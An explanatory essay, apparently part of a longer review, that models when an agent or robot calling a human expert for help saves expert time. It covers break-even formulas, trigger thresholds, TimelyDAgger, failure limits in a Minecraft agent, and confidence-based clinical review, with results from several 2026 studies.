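The new version reduces interventions by 86% and expert time by 38%, but its supervisors catch fewer errors. When they review for longer, they catch as many as before, but the saving in expert time falls to 23%. Less thorough review accounted for 23 of the 60 minutes that the new version seemed to save.

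Twelve supervisors are too few to establish that people catch fewer errors with the new version. They caught 36 of 60 planted errors with the old version and 24 of 60 with the new one. Even if each catch were independent, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 18. A real report would therefore also give the range across supervisors and their level of experience.

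## When does letting the agent call for help save expert time?

A supervisor who watches a whole run of length N spends N on it, however often she steps in. If the agent calls her instead, each call takes two switches and some active time, d, so k calls take k(2L + d). She also has to repair whatever goes wrong when the agent should have called and didn't. If that happens m times and each repair takes time r, letting the agent call saves expert time when

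k(2L + d) + m·r < N

Suppose the run lasts an hour, switching to or from a call takes the expert 15 seconds, and the active part of a call takes 30 seconds. Each call then takes a minute, so twenty calls take 20 minutes and save 40 compared with watching the whole run. Two missed calls that each take 20 minutes to repair cancel the saving.

The number of calls she can afford depends heavily on switching time. The last column assumes no missed calls.

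| Time per switch | Cost of one call | Cost of twenty calls | Calls per hour at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (average driving takeover) | 35 s | 12 min | 102 |
| 15 s | 1 min | 20 min | 60 |
| 2 min (technician comes from her desk) | 4.5 min | 90 min | 13 |

With two-minute switches, twenty calls would take longer than the run itself, and the technician would do better to stay beside the robot.

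### Missed calls, false calls and where to set the trigger

Robots fail to call for help often enough to matter. In the fabric-folding experiment with LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger, five of the 20 attempts failed because the robot didn't call. A more sensitive trigger would miss fewer calls but make more false ones, which also take up expert time.

Suppose the supervisor in the example needs 15 seconds to see that nothing is wrong. A false call then takes 45 seconds of her time, including the two switches. A missed call takes 20 minutes, 19 more than the one-minute call that would have prevented it. The agent can therefore make up to 25 false calls to avoid one missed call and still save her time.

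The same figures give the best setting for the trigger. If p is the probability that the agent needs help, calling is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false call takes 0.75 minutes of expert time and a missed one takes an extra 19 minutes, the agent should call whenever the probability that it needs help is above about 4%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to computer-security alerts. It assumes that missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

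Most calls near such a low threshold are false alarms. At a 5% chance of trouble, the supervisor finds nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. The formula optimistically assumes that she checks the twentieth call as carefully as the first.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with language models as the overseers. When they saw no record of how another system had reached its answer, they missed 1.4% of flawed answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. A detailed record reduced the misses to zero but raised the rejections to 60%. In 1,000 answers, half of them flawed, the detailed record would prevent seven misses and add 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

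The harm a false call does also depends on what happens next. *RESCUE* (2026) studied alarms that stop a robot and restart its task without involving a person. In one test, the monitor caught 88% of failures but also raised an alarm in 7.25% of the runs that didn't need one. A false alarm throws away work that was going well, so the alarms would have been a net benefit only if the false-alarm rate had been about 1% or lower.

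In *ReplayRCA* (2026), by contrast, language models supervised other agents, and false alarms did little harm. One supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, intervened in 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, but this hardly changed the results.

*CURA* (2026) tests an alarm for agents that operate computers. The alarm flagged 46 of 290 successful runs. When the researchers repeated those 46 with a supervising model on call, 38 succeeded again. Two of the eight failures involved no intervention, so the supervisor can have caused at most six. Evaluators should therefore count any harm from unnecessary help as well as the time it takes.

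### When someone has to watch anyway

The break-even condition so far assumes that a watching supervisor catches every problem, but in practice she misses some. The time to repair those belongs on the right-hand side of the condition, next to N. In the example, if she would have missed one of the two problems that the agent failed to report, letting the agent call for help still saves 20 minutes.

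The people who supervised Jiang and colleagues' four-legged robot said they noticed trouble mostly from visible signs, such as the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to places it had already explored. A robot that moves normally while doing the wrong thing gives no such sign. Participants also found it hard to divide their attention between the robot and their other task, so a busy supervisor may miss even the visible signs.

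When a missed call can do serious harm, time saved on watching matters much less. Suppose the damage from one missed call takes 1,000 hours of work to repair. The 40 minutes saved in each hour would then be worth it only if the agent missed fewer than one call in 1,500 hours. Showing that the agent meets this standard also takes a long time. If a rare event never occurs in n hours, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n per hour. Someone would therefore have to watch the agent for 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work, and find no missed calls.

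Until there is evidence of this kind, the supervisor has to watch the whole run, so the trigger doesn't reduce her watching time. It can still alert her to problems she would otherwise miss. If she misses one problem instead of two because of the trigger, it saves 20 minutes of repairs.

### Older triggers did no better on the road

If an agent learns from its supervisor, letting it call for help should save expert time without reducing how much it learns. When Cai and colleagues gave every method the same amount of the expert's attention in MetaDrive, the two older triggers, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, reached 60% and 58% success, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the triggers brought no visible benefit.

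The triggers had collected more than twice as many expert actions, so the average action must have taught the agent less. Cai and colleagues found signs of both kinds of error. On a simplified road, ThriftyDAgger still called the expert on straight stretches after 2,000 steps of training. Agents trained with either trigger were also slower than AIM's agent to learn the expert's actions in situations that required sudden braking or a sharp turn.

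Watching is a poor use of an expert's time when the agent seldom makes a mistake she would correct. In MiniGrid, HG-DAgger's expert found something to correct on only about a tenth of the steps she watched, while the older triggers used all of the expert's steps for teaching. Agents trained with the older triggers succeeded about twice as often as HG-DAgger's. In heavy traffic, HG-DAgger's expert acted on nearly half of the steps and chose them better than the triggers did.

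### Calling at the right moment

A trigger can also call for help during the right run but at the wrong time. The expert ends up demonstrating things the robot can already do if the call comes too early, and first has to undo the robot's mistake if it comes too late. Zhao and colleagues developed TimelyDAgger to find the moment in between.

One experiment tested how the timing of expert help affected the training of a simulated robot. The robot had to open a drawer, grasp an object inside and put it in its place, but the object lay at an unfamiliar angle, so the robot needed help with the grasp. The expert took over at one of six fixed times and completed the task, and each version of the robot trained on the same number of expert actions. The trained robot succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over at the start, compared with 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80.

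TimelyDAgger is for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One part of the network interprets the scene and passes a list of numbers to the part that chooses the movements. Zhao and colleagues recorded these lists during successful demonstrations and found the main directions in which they vary. In a new situation, TimelyDAgger measures how much of the list these directions can't reproduce. The robot calls for help when this remainder exceeds a threshold, because a large remainder means that the situation, as the robot interprets it, is unlike the demonstrations.

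The expert's first moves after each takeover then adjust the threshold:

- If she reverses the robot's last movement, the call came too late, and the threshold goes down.
- If she does what the robot would have done, the call came too early, and the threshold goes up.
- Otherwise it stays the same.

Each adjustment multiplies the threshold by a fixed factor. With a step size of 0.1, for example, a late call lowers it by about 10%. The expert doesn't have to label anything, because the method gets this information from help she has given anyway.

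Zhao and colleagues tested 15 combinations of task and model, again with equal numbers of expert actions. TimelyDAgger produced the most successful robot in 13 of them.

| How the expert's demonstrations began | Average success over the 15 combinations |
|---|---|
| At the start of the task | 49% |
| After a visible failure ("human-gated") | 47% |
| When Diff-DAgger, an older trigger, called | 52% |
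| When TimelyDAgger called | 70% |

The figures in the human-gated row are probably too low. The expert in these simulations was a program that followed a fixed rule and took over only after a failure. A person would often see the failure coming and take over sooner.

Equal numbers of actions don't mean equal expert time. The expert always finished the task after taking over, so the later a takeover began, the shorter it was, and collecting the same number of actions required more takeovers. For example, a budget of 1,000 actions would be filled by five takeovers of 200 actions or ten of 100, and the ten would take twice as much switching time. The budget also counts only the recordings used for training, so it leaves out the expert's unsuccessful attempts.

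On a real robot that had to plug in a cable, TimelyDAgger again did best in both new positions tested. Those results come from selected sequences of 30 trials per method, so they are weaker evidence than the simulations.

### How many failures should the agent allow itself?

Software agents can use a much simpler trigger, a count of failures. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, tested one in the video game Minecraft, where a language model had to make objects such as a stone pickaxe. The agent splits the job into smaller steps, and a step fails if it takes too long. The agent retries on its own until it has failed more than a set number of times in a row, then calls a human expert. The experts were ten people who had played the game before.

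For the pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the human share of the total time from almost 30% to 10%. With a limit above three, the success rate fell sharply because the agent got into situations it couldn't recover from. When the agent had to make a wooden sword, which takes fewer steps, it still succeeded every time with a limit of five. The best limit therefore depends on how much damage the agent can do while it keeps trying.

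A higher limit also made it much harder to predict how long the pickaxe would take. The agent sometimes solved the problem on a later attempt, but sometimes repeated the same mistake for a long time. This delay needn't take up the expert's time if she is doing other work, but someone may be waiting for the result.

It also makes the human share harder to interpret, because the share falls when the agent wastes more of its own time. A drop from 30% to 10% means that expert time fell by two-thirds if the total time stayed the same, but by only one-third if the total doubled. Wang and colleagues also report expert time in seconds. For the pickaxe, it levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds however high they set the limit. They interpret this as the time a person needs to diagnose a gap in the agent's knowledge and explain how to fill it.

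How much of the expert's time this takes depends on how the agent asks. In one version, the expert had to work out the problem from a log of what the agent had done. In another, a second language model asked the expert specific questions and turned the answers into a plan.

| Hard tasks | No help | Expert reads the log | Expert answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 68% | 82% |
| Expert time | none | 310 s | 79 s |
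| Total time | not reported | 1,514 s | 1,266 s |
| Human share | none | 20.5% | 6.3% |

Both versions used the same rule for calling, yet the questions reduced expert time by 74%. Better questions can therefore save as much time as a better rule for calling. The figures cover only the time from when the expert began to read until she sent her advice, so they leave out the time she would need to interrupt other work and return to it.

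### Equal accuracy, unequal review

An agent can also finish its work first and then decide, often based on its own confidence, whether a person should check it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the quality of that confidence estimate matters. Its evaluation method, READY, looks for the least human review an agent needs to reach a required reliability.

They applied it to 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The system accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. Overall reliability is then

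R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Here c is the share of verdicts the system accepts, a is the share of accepted verdicts that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases the clinician gets right. No clinician took part in the experiment, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed h was 90%.

They chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability was above the 76% target. The first row below comes from the half used to choose thresholds, and the other rows come from the test half.

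| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accepted verdicts that were correct | 78% | 84% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, per 1,000 cases | 133 | 114 |
| Overall reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest h at which the agent still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether its verdicts were correct. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong verdict, its confidence was higher for the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 therefore had fewer missed calls (wrong verdicts that nobody reviewed), even though it requested fewer reviews.

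These percentages are shares of cases, so they don't directly measure expert time. In 1,000 cases, a clinician would review 392 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and 296 of Sonnet 5's. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 65 hours and 49 hours. But an agent that is good at recognising difficult cases may send the clinician the ones that take longest. If Sonnet 5's cases took 14 minutes each, they would take 69 hours in total, and GPT-5.4 would require less expert time. Chatrath and colleagues note that review effort can vary from case to case, and their method can use measurements of that effort where they exist.

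The comparison at a single target is also rather noisy, as they point out, because some agents state only a few levels of confidence, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and met the target only by sending every case to a clinician. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen was better at recognising its mistakes, but it needed almost twice as many reviews because its nearest workable threshold overshot the target.

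The result also depends on how accurate the clinician is assumed to be. If reviewers got only 75% of their cases right, Sonnet 5 would still pass but GPT-5.4 would not. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) examines the same problem in terms of cost. Under its standard assumptions, sending uncertain cases to a person saved money only if the person got fewer than 18% of them wrong. When the penalty for a missed case rose tenfold, the highest price worth paying for a review rose only about fivefold.

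### When the agent can look for the answer itself

Software agents often have another option, which is to search for the missing information. An agent that buys supplies might not know the latest acceptable delivery date. It can ask the manager or look through earlier orders, where the date may or may not appear. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice for several agents that share one person. They charge for four things separately:

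| Cost | What the agent pays for | Expert time? |
|---|---|---|
| κ | each question it submits, because the question interrupts the person | yes |
| η | each answer, because the person spends time on it | yes |
| w | each period in which its task is unfinished | no |
| c | each search | no |

The total cost is the sum of these over all the agents. κ corresponds roughly to the two switches in the break-even condition, and η to the active time. Separating them matters because an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first, in which case κ still counts toward the total but η does not.

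How long an agent should search before asking an expert depends on how much expert time an interruption takes. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, but after three failures the next has only about 8%. In one example with these probabilities, an agent that has nothing else to do should ask at once if an interruption takes up to 1.5 times as much expert time as an answer. It should search once before asking if the interruption takes three times as much, and make three searches if it takes eight times as much.

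An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner. For example, it can compare suppliers' prices while it waits for the manager, whereas a search would take time away from that work. In another example, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of such work is added. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses human attention.

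Their objective is total cost, however, and the policy that minimises it doesn't always take the least expert time. In the same example, letting agents withdraw questions lowers the total cost by about 1%, from 3.60 to 3.55, because tasks finish earlier. But the agent now always asks at the start, and the expected cost of interruptions and answers rises by 75%, from 1.00 to 1.75. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the values chosen for κ and η, so an organisation that wants to protect its experts' time should measure both before using such a model.

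When several agents have questions, which one a person should answer first depends on all of them. Suppose an urgent agent will probably find its answer in the records and a less urgent one probably won't. If these are the only two, the person should help the urgent one first. But if there is also a third agent that can't find its answer by searching, it can be better to start with the less urgent one, because the urgent agent will probably solve its own problem in the meantime and the person can then help the third.

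Calculating the best order exactly takes too long for large groups of tasks, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from pairs. They calculate how much two agents delay each other by sharing one person, and count that delay against each decision to ask. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this method's cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. It was 18% lower than the cost of always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than the cost of searching once before asking.

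They also tested the method on groups of four language-model agents that chose suppliers. A program played the manager and always gave the right answer. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the method saved nothing compared with always asking. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time, the method reduced the total cost by 11% on average and the number of questions from four to three. The saving varied widely, with only ten groups in each condition.

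With the fees Wang and colleagues chose, nearly all of the cost in that last condition came from delay, and only about 5% came from the manager's time. The 11% therefore mostly reflects how much sooner the tasks finished. The fall in questions is a better indicator of expert time, and it suggests a saving of about a quarter.

In the model, the person can answer at most one question per period, but Wang and colleagues note that people often check in and answer several at once, which would change the break-even calculation. If the supervisor in the hour-long example answered her twenty calls in four batches of five, she would switch eight times instead of forty and spend 12 minutes instead of 20. With a call every three minutes, each call would wait six minutes on average for an answer, so batching suits agents that can work on something else while they wait.
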